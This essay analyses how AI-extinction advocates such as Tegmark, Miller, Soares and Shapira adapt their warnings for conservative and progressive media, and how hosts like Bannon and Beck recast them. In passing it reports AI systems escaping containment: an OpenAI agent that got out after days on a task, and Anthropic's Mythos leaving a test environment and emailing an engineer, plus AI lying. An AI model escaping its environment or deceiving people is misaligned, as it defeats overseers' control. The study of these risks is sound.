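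The OpenAI incident shows where the comparison with drugs and sandwiches falls short. Drug regulators decide what a company may sell, and OpenAI had not sold this agent to anyone. By Tegmark's own account, the company had launched it internally, and it spent four and a half days on its task before it got out, so a rule about releasing products would have come too late. Drug trials can also do harm, but only to the volunteers. Tegmark did offer a rule that applies earlier, a red line against "recursive self-improvement," in which an AI system builds a more capable successor by itself. He called this digital gain-of-function research, after the experiments that make viruses more dangerous. That phrase would have appealed to the *War Room* audience, given Bannon's history with Fauci.

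Tegmark changed where he drew the line between tools and superintelligence. In October 2025 he contrasted useful existing products with a dangerous future machine. Nine months later he contrasted passive chatbots, which he called "so yesterday," with agents that go out into the world to pursue their own goals. This made the threat seem more immediate, but it also stretched the evidence. People had given OpenAI's agent its task, and the agent found only the method for itself. That fits MIRI's point about Stockfish, that a system pursuing a goal finds a way around obstacles, better than it fits the idea of a machine with strange desires.

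Tegmark again cited Altman as evidence of what AI's builders want, but this time he pointed to a blog post in which, he said, Altman had written that humans would be the first species to create their own successor. He no longer mentioned merging with machines or his son. Instead of the poll, he relied on the fears of people inside the companies, many of whom had written that control might be lost within two years. He spent more time on labor than on family, and his argument was one Bannon could have made. Companies give robots two arms and two legs, Tegmark said, so that the robots can replace every kind of worker and the workers' wages can go to the machines' owners.

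Some of these changes have nothing to do with politics, since the hosts asked different questions and the hacking gave Tegmark a news story that had not existed in October. The interview with The World is a fairer comparison for *War Room*, because it came about a week after the same statement. There Tegmark used the tools argument, cited Altman's essay and talked about his own son, as he had with Bannon. He also compared humanity to tigers in a zoo, whose keepers are smarter than they are, cited Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that intelligent machines would end up in charge, and spoke openly of extinction. He seems to have left all three out on *War Room*. If so, Bannon's listeners heard less than public radio's about why a smarter machine would be dangerous. On *Democracy Now!* he used the zoo comparison again but not the word "extinction", so right-wing audiences were not the only ones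 with whom he left it out.

None of these hosts pressed him very hard. He faced more resistance in December 2025 from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in a debate that Liron Shapira moderated. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* lists among its subjects the risks of one country banning the technology alone and the option of making companies legally liable for harm while leaving them free to build.

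By July 2026 Tegmark was citing Bannon as an ally. He told the *Democracy Now!* audience that a fast-growing coalition, from Bernie Sanders to "people like Steve Bannon," wanted AI companies to meet safety standards, as the makers of sandwiches, cars and medicines do. That demand is milder than the one Bannon had signed, which called for a prohibition.

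## Which arguments did other guests choose for nationalist audiences?

Tegmark made much the same case on each program, trimming it to suit the audience. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further at NatCon in September 2025, rebuilding the case around things his listeners already wanted to protect. Nate Soares and Liron Shapira told conservative hosts roughly what they tell everyone.

### Miller's case at NatCon

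Miller spoke for 15 minutes and later published the full text, so his talk is the clearest example of how an advocate might adapt the warning for nationalists. It also led to his interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many Trump administration staffers, and Miller thought most attendees would call themselves Christians.

He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and joked that "there are still four or five of us around in academia." He said he had followed AI for 35 years, since working on neural networks and robots at Stanford and the University of Sussex. That is more technical background than his job suggests, though the work predates today's systems by decades. He argued that superintelligence is a "false god" that would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work,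 marriage and religion.

He began with the threat to human survival. Nobody understands current systems, he said, because engineers do not program them like ordinary software. A leading model has more than a trillion numerical settings, and a person would need about 130,000 years to read them aloud. He soon turned to other people's views, saying that a quarter of the public thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction this century, that hundreds of leading researchers agree, and that the head of every major AI company has warned of the risk. He named four of these executives but not Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also intends to build superintelligence. He said that most safety experts put p(doom) at 20 percent or more and that his own figure is well over 50. He compared the situation to Russian roulette, with the experts arguing only about whether the revolver holds one round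 or five.

Miller did not explain why a superintelligence would kill anyone. He skipped the steps about training failing to control an AI's goals and machines treating correction as an obstacle. He relied instead on testimony, which takes less time but which listeners who distrust experts can easily dismiss.

He then admitted that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about extinction, because they see the risk as speculative or distant. So he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the AI industry's best case came true.

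He said that students already use AI to cheat in every class, and that he has gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. He thinks the industry wants to give each child a superintelligent tutor, like the interactive book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. He granted that such tutors could be excellent, but he objected that the companies would choose the tutors' values, and would pick "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values" over conservatism and Christianity.

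Miller spent the most time on work. He argued that a machine able to learn any job would also learn the new jobs that economists often say will replace the lost ones, and would do so sooner than people could retrain. Everyone would then live on government payments, he said, funded by taxes on AI companies. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, nearly $60,000 for each American, and asked how long the companies would go on paying. He said husbands would no longer be breadwinners, every mother would become a "welfare queen," and every child a ward of the state. Without the language about welfare queens, this argument has little to do with nationalism. One of Miller's critics thought the point about depending on the companies' generosity should persuade people on the left even more.

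On marriage, Miller warned that the companies want people to form their closest relationships with AI partners, and that young people who tried one would find no human good enough. He disclosed that he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children, and defended it as AI built for a single job. On religion, he cited Pope Leo XIV's concern for human dignity and described most American developers as liberal atheists with a "god-shaped hole in their souls." He said they fill it with faith in a coming "sand-god," a name that refers to the sand used to make silicon chips.

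These arguments have a great practical advantage, because a listener who gives extinction no chance can accept them all. But they assume that companies can choose an AI's values and keep control of it, which the extinction argument denies. A company can indoctrinate children through a tutor only if it can give the machine the values it wants, and it can pay taxes on the machine's earnings only if it still controls the machine. Miller was describing what the industry hopes for, so he did not contradict himself. Still, a listener who mainly remembers the tutor may conclude that the problem with superintelligence is who owns it.

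Other speakers were already making many of these arguments. UnHerd, a British opinion site, reports that Senator Josh Hawley attacked a tech-driven "post-humanist agenda" in a plenary speech, and that one audience member called AI a bigger threat to national conservatism than the Chinese Communist Party. Hawley also spoke about unemployment caused by AI. Miller's extinction argument was more unusual for this audience, but he moved on from it early.

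### Immigrants, traitors and Shyam Sankar

Miller opened his section on work by saying that national conservatives oppose admitting millions of immigrants who want jobs or welfare but do not share the country's traditions. He argued that the Trump administration wants stronger borders, yet seems delighted for companies to grow "alien intelligences" inside American data centers. He said a few superintelligences could copy themselves into billions, far faster than immigrants could "out-breed" the native population, and would take people's jobs without assimilating, marrying or worshipping.

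The comparison explains well that software can multiply faster than any population and that its goals may differ from people's. It also presents AI as a kind of problem for which the audience already has a policy. But immigrants marry, worship and assimilate, so they differ from the machines on most of the points Miller listed. The passage gets its force from hostility to immigrants, and people who don't share that hostility will probably find it repellent. It also suggests a weak remedy. A country with strict borders can still admit newcomers who fit in, so a nationalist might settle for a patriotic AI made in America. Miller ruled that out later, in his argument about the race with China, by saying that an American-made superintelligence would be just as ruinous.

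He wanted treaties, strict regulation, and a worldwide campaign to shame and shun anyone trying to build superintelligence. He said conservatives should call the project evil and regard the people behind it as a danger to children and as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith." Each label appeals to a different loyalty, so a listener who is unmoved by the threat to the species may still be angry on behalf of the nation or the church. Shame can also influence people who are not yet bound by any law, and AI companies depend on skilled staff who could work elsewhere.

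The moral charge is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. Miller cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others, as witnesses to the danger, but he also wanted his audience to treat them as traitors. An admission against one's own interest can be credible even from someone of bad character, but it is odd to ask an audience to trust these men's judgment and despise their characters. Soares's version of the argument does not depend on the developers being wicked. Miller made the same accusation on Shapira's podcast, in an episode titled *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, where he called the work "frankly evil," so he wasn't merely telling conservatives what they wanted to hear.

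A few hours after his talk, Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a company best known for selling data software to military and intelligence agencies. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a repost of the opening of The Verge's story, places the exchange in a breakout room at the end of a panel called "The Need for Heroism," which included Sankar. Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry was run by "feminized transhumanists" who "explicitly want mass unemployment" and plan a communism based on universal basic income. He said they regard humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, a term for the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

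This claim was harsher than the one in his talk, where he had said that AI executives expect mass unemployment and propose government payments as the only long-term answer. Expecting unemployment and preparing for it is different from wanting it. Sankar was also an odd person to accuse of globalism, given Palantir's customers and the speech he had just made in praise of American founders.

The Verge described Miller's talk as a call for a "literal holy war." The phrase does not occur in Miller's text, which asks for stigma and ostracism, but his use of words like "apostates" and his demand to shut development down "with extreme prejudice" help explain the description. According to *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, no one at the conference seemed to agree with Sankar by the end. That is a reporter's impression, and it is weak evidence of Miller's own influence because so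 many other speakers were suspicious of the industry.

### Did Miller mean it?

Miller posted his text on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism, a movement with large donors, has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. By Miller's own account, most AI safety advocates lean left. One reader asked whether Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, could really oppose atheism and transhumanism. If he didn't, the reader said, it was disrespectful and manipulative to talk to conservatives as though he shared their fear of atheism and genetic engineering.

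Miller said he had considered himself an atheist for several decades but now calls himself agnostic, because there is a slight chance that the universe is a simulation whose programmers are, for practical purposes, gods. He does not object to regenerative medicine, various reproductive technologies, or polygenic screening, which estimates an embryo's traits from many genes at once, and he accepts gradual genetic improvement of human beings. But he opposes replacing humanity with machines, and he thinks transhumanism has become entangled with a movement that welcomes this. He also thinks atheists in AI safety have been too contemptuous of religion to reach believers.

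The charge is weakest on genetic engineering, which Miller does not attack in his text, although he includes artificial wombs in his picture of a future without marriage. His opposition to radical transhumanism seems sincere, even though he lists longevity among his interests on his forum profile. He has also made the arguments about work and relationships outside conservative settings. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, an interview with the newsletter writer Art Keller, he predicted that mass unemployment would bring a mass loss of self-esteem, meaning and sexual attraction, and would make the disruptions of the late 1960s look trivial.

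Miller's appeals to religion are harder to defend. A speaker of any belief can fairly tell Christians that superintelligence threatens what they value. But Miller said "our faith" and mocked developers for their atheism, and he did not tell the audience that he had been an atheist for most of his career. Catholics in the room might also have wanted to know his views on screening embryos, which their church condemns. Miller said he tried to meet conservatives "where they are," but in the passages on religion he also gave the impression that he shared their faith.

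Another reader disputed Miller's claim to the conference that people who know more about AI generally have a higher p(doom). The reader saw no evidence for this, and pointed out that Google, Meta and other companies employ many people who understand the technology deeply and keep improving it, which they would hardly do if their understanding convinced them that it would kill everyone. A few famous researchers have grown more pessimistic, but people who share their fears publicize every such change of mind, while nobody has much reason to publicize the experts who read the arguments and remain unconvinced.

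Miller narrowed his claim to knowledge of AI risk and AI safety. He added that developers have strong incentives not to learn much about either, since they could lose their peace of mind, their careers and their shares in the company. The reader replied that someone who has never considered the danger starts with an estimate near zero, so almost any reading will raise it. This does not show that people already familiar with the arguments become more worried as they learn more. Safety organizations also have incentives of their own, and causation may run the other way, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

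The reader made the stronger argument in this exchange. Miller's point about incentives might explain why informed people disagree with him, but it isn't evidence that information makes people worry.

### Soares on the right and on the left

Soares presented the thesis of his book to The American Conservative, saying that the leading AI companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at every mental task, and that success would probably end humanity. He also led with extinction in his interview with Allen, shortly before Miller's, though Miller considered the subject too remote to dwell on.

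Soares made his fuller case in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), an interview for an audience already interested in AI risk. Besides his usual points about opaque systems and the lack of a second try, he argued that intelligence may have thresholds beyond which abilities jump. He also compared alignment to computer security, where a defense must withstand an opponent searching for its weakest point, and concluded that alignment is close to impossible at present. In the political scientist Yascha Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he discussed why AI is harder to control than traditional software and when it would be too late to contain it.

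Two of Soares's other hosts oppose Trump. Rick Wilson is a former Republican strategist who co-founded the Lincoln Project, which campaigns against the president. The Lincoln Project's *AI* (2025) is billed as a "brutally funny" conversation about "billionaires racing to build digital gods." Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026) is Todd Zwillich's interview with Soares for the daily program *What a Day*. Crooked Media is a progressive company started by former aides to Barack Obama.

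| Program and date | Audience | What the conversation emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| *TAC Right Now* (The American Conservative), probably autumn 2025 | Nationalist conservatives | Companies are on course to build machines smarter than people, which would probably end humanity |
| Future of Life Institute podcast, 18 September 2025 | People interested in AI risk | Technical reasons for pessimism, and an international ban |
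| *The World Unpacked* (Carnegie Endowment), 2025 | Foreign-policy readers | Whether the US, China and others could agree to a freeze, and how Soares mourns a future he fears is lost |
| Rick Wilson's podcast (The Lincoln Project), 4 November 2025 | Opponents of Trump | Billionaires, greed, hubris and weak regulation |
| *What a Day* (Crooked Media), 4 September 2026 | Progressives | Recent AI hacks, the political debate over AI, and Vice President JD Vance's remarks about the end times |

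The argument changes most in whom it blames. Wilson, a Trump opponent, hosts a program that blames rich men who think they are building gods. Miller and Bannon, who support the president, blame much the same people in different words, although the theory of AI risk doesn't require a villain. Soares can partly agree, since greed may be why companies build the machine, but people would die because the machine is indifferent. The Lincoln Project credits him with explaining how greed, hubris and unexpected behavior in the systems themselves could be fatal.

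The proposed remedies also vary. Soares asks for an international agreement, which suits Carnegie's audience, while Crooked Media gave its listeners the phone number for Congress. Miller thought religion was especially important for nationalists, but it came up on the progressive program because the vice president had been talking about the end times on another podcast. The hacks also came up because they happened to be in the news.

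Producers wrote most of these descriptions to attract listeners, so they show the hosts' interests at least as clearly as they show Soares's choices. The descriptions are consistent with Soares presenting the same thesis everywhere and letting each host decide what to do with it, but they don't rule out smaller adjustments in wording or tone.

### Shapira and Joe Allen

Liron Shapira appeared on *War Room Battleground* in January 2026, with Allen as the only host. The format allowed more detail than a short news segment. Five days later, Shapira reposted the conversation as a 31-minute episode of *Doom Debates*, with a chapter list that shows how they spent the time.

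Allen began with Shapira's p(doom), which is about 50 percent. Shapira's *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, aimed at a different audience, has the same figure in its title. They then spent less than two minutes on how an AI might take over and about one minute on when AI might match human abilities. The longest chapter, at more than six minutes, covers performance tests and whether AI has passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The next longest, at nearly six minutes, is about raising a family while believing that the world may well end. The conversation then turned to a grassroots campaign for survival and closed with an appeal for a global wake-up call.

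Like Miller, Shapira spent little time on how extinction would happen and a lot on children, which one might not expect from someone who runs a podcast about doom. But he talked about his own family and fears, and did not need to adopt anyone else's view of marriage or the nation.

Shapira also told Allen's audience that he is usually a techno-optimist, which was risky on a show that had warned against transhumanism for years. He says so elsewhere too. His recording of a 2023 debate with effective accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, includes a segment on why he is an accelerationist "at heart." He makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks it would probably escape control. Allen objects to the ambition to surpass human limits, so he would presumably still oppose superintelligence if someone solved the control problem, whereas Shapira could welcome it.

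Allen also does not share the doomers' pessimism about the odds. He does see political potential in their warnings, so he and Shapira probably had most in common in the chapter on grassroots organizing. Allen seems to like the way Shapira argues. On a fundraising page for Shapira's podcast, Manifund's *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, Allen praises him for "not just simply berating people" and for not being an evangelist. The compliment is hardly neutral, since it appears on a page meant to attract donors, but it is telling that a *War Room* host chose to praise restraint. Shapira himself is less apologetic about alarming people, and says in his *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* that "fearmongering gets a bad rap."

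### What each approach gains and risks

Miller considered his talk a success because people asked good questions and conservative media followed up, but that interest does not show that they agreed with him. He also did not need to tailor his argument to get onto *War Room*, since Allen had just interviewed Soares about extinction. The better reason for his approach is that, by his account, people shrug at warnings of extinction. The Seismic Foundation's research on the general public suggests the same. If most listeners will not act on fear of extinction, an advocate who offers no other argument may be wasting the invitation.

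Listeners may accept the other worries without taking up the one about extinction. A company could sell a Christian tutor, and Congress could restrict AI companions or protect certain jobs, without making superintelligence any less deadly. Miller's most partisan lines also spread most widely. When readers of the forum LessWrong attacked the talk based on The Verge's report, he complained in the comments under *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that they had not read the talk, and that it discussed extinction in some detail. He was right, but if a speaker calls developers traitors, reporters will probably quote that rather than an estimate of p(doom).

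Soares has less to explain when a conservative listener hears him on a progressive show, which matters because he wants governments with opposed politics to agree on a ban. But a bare warning lets the host decide whom to blame and what to propose, and it may seem dismissive to people with more immediate concerns. Shapira ran into this second problem in a live question-and-answer session about two weeks after his *War Room* appearance, when he argued heatedly over whether people who fear extinction must also take up short-term harms, such as data centers' water use, to build a political coalition.

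An advocate who thinks the water issue is minor but campaigns on it to please environmentalists has Miller's problem with the politics reversed, and is open to the same charge of manipulation as an agnostic who talks about "our faith." Shapira's conversation with Allen about raising children suggests a way to avoid some of this. Shapira worries about his children's future, as parents on the right do, so he could speak to that concern without pretending to share anything else.

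## How do hosts recast misalignment and extinction?

Hosts who take a guest's warning seriously often change its cause, culprit or remedy when they repeat it. They may blame a plot by AI's owners rather than a machine nobody can control, or treat an engineering problem as a spiritual one. They may present a danger to everyone as a danger to American workers, or turn a demand for limits into a case for breaking up the companies or taking a share in them. Sometimes, though, they repeat the claim accurately.

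### From the machine to its owners

*The Last Invention*, a documentary podcast about the race to build AI, aired both the researchers' version and Bannon's within about three months. In its episode *The AI Doomers*, released on 6 November 2025, Soares and another safety researcher, Connor Leahy, make the extinction argument and call for an international ban.

Bannon and Joe Allen appeared on Longview's podcast *The Last Invention* in January 2026. Bannon thought the stakes were enormous and called AI a turning point for the species, but according to the producers' notes, he blamed "broligarch" elites for pushing society into techno-feudalism. In his account, the public pays for secretive laboratories and loses its jobs, leverage and eventually autonomy. Bannon and Allen wanted to break up Big Tech, force the laboratories to be transparent, and stop Washington from overriding state oversight.

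In Soares's version, nobody ends up in charge of the machine, while in Bannon's its owners are in charge of everything. Bannon's version assumes, like Miller's point about tutors, that the machine obeys its owners. His listeners therefore have good reason to fear a superintelligence that works as intended, but they hear little about one that doesn't. On secrecy, Soares complains that engineers cannot read the goals inside their own systems, while Bannon complains that the public cannot see inside the companies. A transparency law could fix the second problem, but a company that published everything it knew would still not know its system's goals. The producers' notes are only a summary and may leave out technical points that Allen made.

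Bannon already had this theory of who was taking over the country and fitted AI into it. He didn't form the theory by twisting what his guests told him. Livingston, in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, found it in an interview Bannon gave to *The New York Times* in July 2024, more than a year before Tegmark appeared on *War Room*. Livingston thinks Bannon took the term from a book by Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing Greek economist.

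In his closing remarks at NatCon in September 2025, reported by The Verge, Bannon moved quickly from AI to its owners. He granted that AI could have great benefits, but said that people were looking into "a bottomless pit," with a downside that nobody understands or can articulate. His claim about understanding is close to what researchers say about current systems, but he was wrong that nobody can articulate the downside, since the extinction argument is an attempt to do so. He then objected to leaving decisions about AI to people in Silicon Valley, whom he described as "on the spectrum" and perhaps not dedicated to the United States. Putting a team of loyal Americans in charge would satisfy that objection even if they understood the technology no better.

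On the day *The AI Doomers* came out, Bannon told his audience, "These people are out of control," in a clip that Media Matters published. Safety researchers describe AI systems in much the same words.

### Playing God

When Beck interviewed Tegmark in late 2025, they discussed Altman's essay about merging with machines. Beck said that Altman "believes he's creating God" and that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet a god of their own making. Beck's remarks change the subject from how a superintelligence would behave to what its builder believes. The extinction argument doesn't depend on Altman's theology, because a devout and humble engineer would have the same trouble giving a machine the right goals.

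Beck then asked how to stop it, and Tegmark's answer was entirely secular. Blaze Media arranged it as four steps:

1. People should reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, which Tegmark called the lobbyists' "number one psy-op trick."
2. They should remember that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control, so neither has an interest in building something that would take power from both.
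3. The government should regulate AI companies as it regulates other industries. Tegmark said that exempting them from safety standards would be "corporate welfare."
4. People who oppose the race should speak up, since they are neither powerless nor Luddites.

Beck accepted this program and added that it would be "the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology." Like Tegmark, he saw the danger in the loss of control. In his earlier remark about God, Beck had attributed a sinister motive to the builders, but he had not substituted that for the technical claim.

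Blaze Media's write-up is less accurate than Beck on this point. It paraphrases Tegmark as saying that a superintelligence would make humans "slaves to a digital master." But in the extinction argument, the machine is indifferent to people and can do every job better than they can, so it would have no reason to enslave them.

In remarks that Salon reported in June 2025, Bannon said that AI's builders wanted money and power, and that they sought eternal life because they did not believe in the Judeo-Christian West. Allen told Salon that when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, he meant it more literally than Allen would. Tucker Carlson's religious framing does not depend on superintelligence. In *Sam Altman’s Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025), a clip from his interview with Altman, he suggests that AI is already a kind of religion because people look to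 it for guidance.

The spiritual version leaves out the explanation of how a machine would escape control, so listeners can't use it to judge whether a particular system is dangerous. But it may preserve the demand for a halt better than the other retellings do, because someone who considers the project blasphemous will not drop the objection when a company passes a safety test or hires a more patriotic chief executive.

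### American workers

Bannon often describes a narrower danger than extinction, which would kill people of every class and country. According to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*, he told ABC News in late 2025 that AI could "crush the working class" and that Republicans would lose the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election because of Trump's support for it. He said he was a capitalist and that this was "crony capitalism."

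Beck's program offers a closer comparison with a safety warning, though the evidence is weaker. A machine-written summary of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), from 11 February, describes a "dire warning from an AI safety researcher," whom it does not name. According to the summary, AI could take half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the free tools most people use are well behind the systems that companies deploy. That gap could hide many kinds of danger, but the summary treats it as a problem for workforce planning. The researcher may have said more, and the software, rather than Beck, may have narrowed the warning to jobs.

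Treating AI as a threat to jobs leaves out the timing of the danger as well as its scale. Unemployment shows up in monthly figures, and a government that reacts badly at first can try something else, but Soares's central fear is that the first attempt has to work. A voter worried about jobs might reasonably wait to see how bad the losses are, and on Soares's account waiting could be fatal. The remedies differ too, since Congress could keep machines out of certain American jobs while the companies went on building superintelligence.

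Bannon could still be right about jobs. AI could ruin many workers without killing anyone, and he would have reason to say so even if he had never met Tegmark. Talking about jobs becomes reframing when an audience hears a warning about extinction and comes away thinking it was about employment.

### Breaking up the companies or buying in

Soares's ban and Tegmark's demand for proof of safety would restrict what companies may do. On *The Last Invention*, Bannon and Allen proposed breaking up Big Tech, which would limit companies' size. A breakup would help with concentrated power, but three smaller laboratories could race as hard as one large laboratory races its rivals now, and a regulator would have more laboratories to watch.

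Public ownership is the other possibility. Salon reported in June 2025 that Bannon wanted Trump to nationalize SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Bannon was feuding with Musk, so this is better evidence of his willingness to use the state against a rival than of his AI policy. A year later, Trump was talking about a stake in the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes him telling reporters on June 5, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," and calling the prospect beautiful.

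A government stake could help the safety cause if it came with enough votes to order a halt. It could also do harm, because a government that earns money from AI has a reason to want more of it. Either way, owning shares in an AI company would neither set a safety standard nor show whether its systems were safe. Trump's word "revolution" suggests that he expected the project to go ahead, with the public as a partner.

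### When the technical claim survives

Beck resisted treating AI as a story about its owners as early as November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within a week. According to The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama*, he thought the media were wrong to present the affair as a story about billionaires and capitalism. He pointed to researchers at the company who had reportedly warned the board that a discovery called Q* could threaten human existence. Beck was repeating a rumor, and his accurate account of the researchers' fear does not show that it was justified. But he shifted attention from the owners to the technology, whereas Bannon did the opposite at NatCon.

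Beck also uses the technical terms correctly. In July 2025, after Musk's company released its Grok 4 model, he explained the difference between narrow AI, which does particular tasks, artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence. The article about it in The Blaze (2025) became part of the record of a House hearing that month. In a conversation with the broadcaster Allie Beth Stuckey, which The Blaze reported, he treated misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. He said that today's surveillance technology would have been horrendous in Hitler's hands, and compared superintelligence to an alien life form that might be hostile. In an episode of *The Glenn Beck Program*, he warned listeners, "Don't mistake output for agency," meaning that a chatbot's talk of feelings doesn't prove that it has any. He was more careful there than Carlson,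 who took AI's lying as a sign of consciousness.

On *War Room*, Allen sometimes corrects Bannon. Bannon had read that AI carried out a thousand attacks on the first day of the war with Iran. In *Iran Continues To Lay Mines In The Strait Of Hormuz* (2026), the episode of 11 March, Allen told him there was no reason to believe that. He said the military had used AI in some of those attacks, but the exact number was secret. He then raised a less sensational but better-founded concern. Official policy requires a human to approve each target, but in many cases the AI makes the initial decision, and if the person has only seconds to check it, approval may mean very little.

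A month later Allen and Bannon spent longer on the control problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It gave limited access to selected businesses, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so that they could fix their systems. The two men discussed Mythos on 8 April in *Confusion Over 10 Point Plan; Strait Remains Closed; The Destruction Of AI* (2026). The automatic transcript has no speaker labels, but the context usually makes clear who is talking.

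Allen said that Anthropic had built the ultimate cyber weapon or, seen another way, "a non-human mind that excels at hacking." He said that nobody had taught Mythos to attack particular browsers or operating systems, and that the ability had emerged when Anthropic enlarged the network and trained it on an immense amount of data. This is the first step of the extinction argument, and Allen explained it well.

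Bannon paused to make sure his listeners had followed, repeating, "It taught itself how to do this." He said the creators seemed to be admitting that they did not control the system, and asked Allen to correct him if he was wrong. Allen corrected him in part, saying that Anthropic could still turn Mythos off and restrict its connections to the outside world, but that nobody had complete control over it while it was running on its own.

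Allen was less careful about attributing motives to AI. He said Mythos had escaped a test environment and emailed an engineer, and he took this as evidence that it had an internal drive to break out. That inference depends on whether anyone had told the model to try to escape, and Allen did not mention whether anyone had.

After a commercial break, the discussion began to shift from the makers' lack of control over their machine to the public's ignorance about the companies. Bannon said the companies were willing to destroy children for money, but his main concern, ahead of that and copyright, was that the public had "no earthly idea" what they were doing, including with government weapons laboratories. When Bannon asked what to do, Allen proposed oversight by an agency accountable to the public, perhaps the Department of Energy because of its experience with nuclear security. Allen also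 gave Anthropic some reluctant credit for not releasing the model. Neither man mentioned extinction. Bannon called Mythos a "company destroyer," which is alarming but much less so than what Soares predicts.

In another April episode, *Massive Populist Protests In Ireland; Stopping Data Centers From Destroying Central Florida*, he called AI "a bomb with the fuse lit" and complained that many people were being paid, apparently to look away. He seems to believe both that the technology is dangerous in itself and that corrupt people are why nobody deals with it.

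A host who repeats a technical claim faithfully may also be repeating what a company wants people to believe. Allen reminded the audience that the account of how serious the flaws were came from Anthropic. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon in 2025 that many of the industry's warnings work as marketing, because talk of superintelligence brings companies money and status. That motive does not make the warnings false, and Acemoglu had come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than he once expected. But the motive makes Bannon's position odd, because he distrusts these companies on almost everything yet believes them about how powerful their products are.

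### Would better owners help?

The history of the companies gives little reason to think that less greedy owners would end the danger. One episode of *The Last Invention* describes how Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among those who warned most loudly about superintelligence and then raced to build it, each believing that only he could do it safely. Tegmark says the executives still believe this. Some of them may also have wanted money or fame, but they feared superintelligence enough to found companies because of it, and that fear sped up the race.

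Beck's audience had already heard much of this from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was on the program in April 2025, before most of the other guests. He said many people at AI companies, especially early on, had thought superintelligence could be the best thing ever to happen or could "literally kill everyone." He had expected OpenAI to work hard on how to control machines smarter than people, saw little effort, and left. Beck remarked that it sounded like a movie everyone had seen, and Kokotajlo answered that the people building it had seen those movies too.

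The Blaze's article about the interview, *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), draws a slightly different lesson, attributing the trouble to worried people quitting and unworried ones running the companies. Kokotajlo's account partly supports this, since leaders who took control of AI seriously would presumably have spent more on it. But he also says that some of the companies began with people who were worried. Even if those people had stayed in charge and spent the money, according to the extinction argument, their good intentions would not have been enough, because nobody yet knows how to give a machine the right goals.

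Populists reply that somebody has to decide whether to stop, and the present owners won't. Allen made a version of this argument at the end of the April segment, when he asked listeners to hold candidates to a pledge to refuse AI money. He said politicians who take the industry's money would probably be the first to kill any real oversight. This is a good answer, because the extinction argument covers what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but politics will determine whether anyone is allowed to. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide halt enforced by governments, and no government will enforce one while the companies have enough influence to prevent it. An advocate who explains the control problem perfectly but ignores the lobbyists may therefore achieve less than Bannon does by attacking them.

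The reply works only if the people who take control would refuse to build the machine and would stop their competitors from building it. Bannon's statements are mixed on this point. At NatCon he objected to who was making the decision, which leaves open whether better people could go ahead. The statement he signed in October 2025 calls for a prohibition with no exception for builders he trusts, though it sets conditions for lifting the ban.

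Bannon was still calling for limits almost a year later. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that he and Sanders agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was too slow to rein it in. The headline of WHRO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) put him on the opposite side from the president. Although he talked about oligarchs and workers, he wanted limits on AI itself, not just a change in who owned it.

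## Can a call for an agreement with China persuade a nationalist audience?

Nate Soares told the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that the United States, China and other countries should stop superintelligence together, and many of the other guests also want an international halt. Their hosts distrust treaties, regard the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy, and can object that China will build superintelligence even if America stops. At a March 2026 event on threats from China, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said that the United States had to win the AI race or the Chinese would "seize the moment and dominate us," according to Breitbart News' *Exclusive* (2026).

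Banks had spoken at NatCon six months earlier, but not everyone there accepted this reasoning. Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, complained that the government was asking Americans to give up everything to beat China, including a happier future for their children. A nationalist can agree with Toscano that the race is no excuse for recklessness and still refuse to negotiate with Beijing, so guests who want an agreement have to overcome that refusal too.

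### Tegmark's two races

On *War Room* in October 2025, Tegmark described two races between the United States and China. One is to make better AI tools, and he is happy for America to try to win it. The other is to build superintelligence, and he thinks neither government will tolerate a system it cannot control.

This argument suits a nationalist audience because it doesn't require trust in Beijing. A listener who believes the Communist Party cares only about keeping power has reason to think it would not hand that power to a machine. Glenn Beck accepted the point when Tegmark made it to him.

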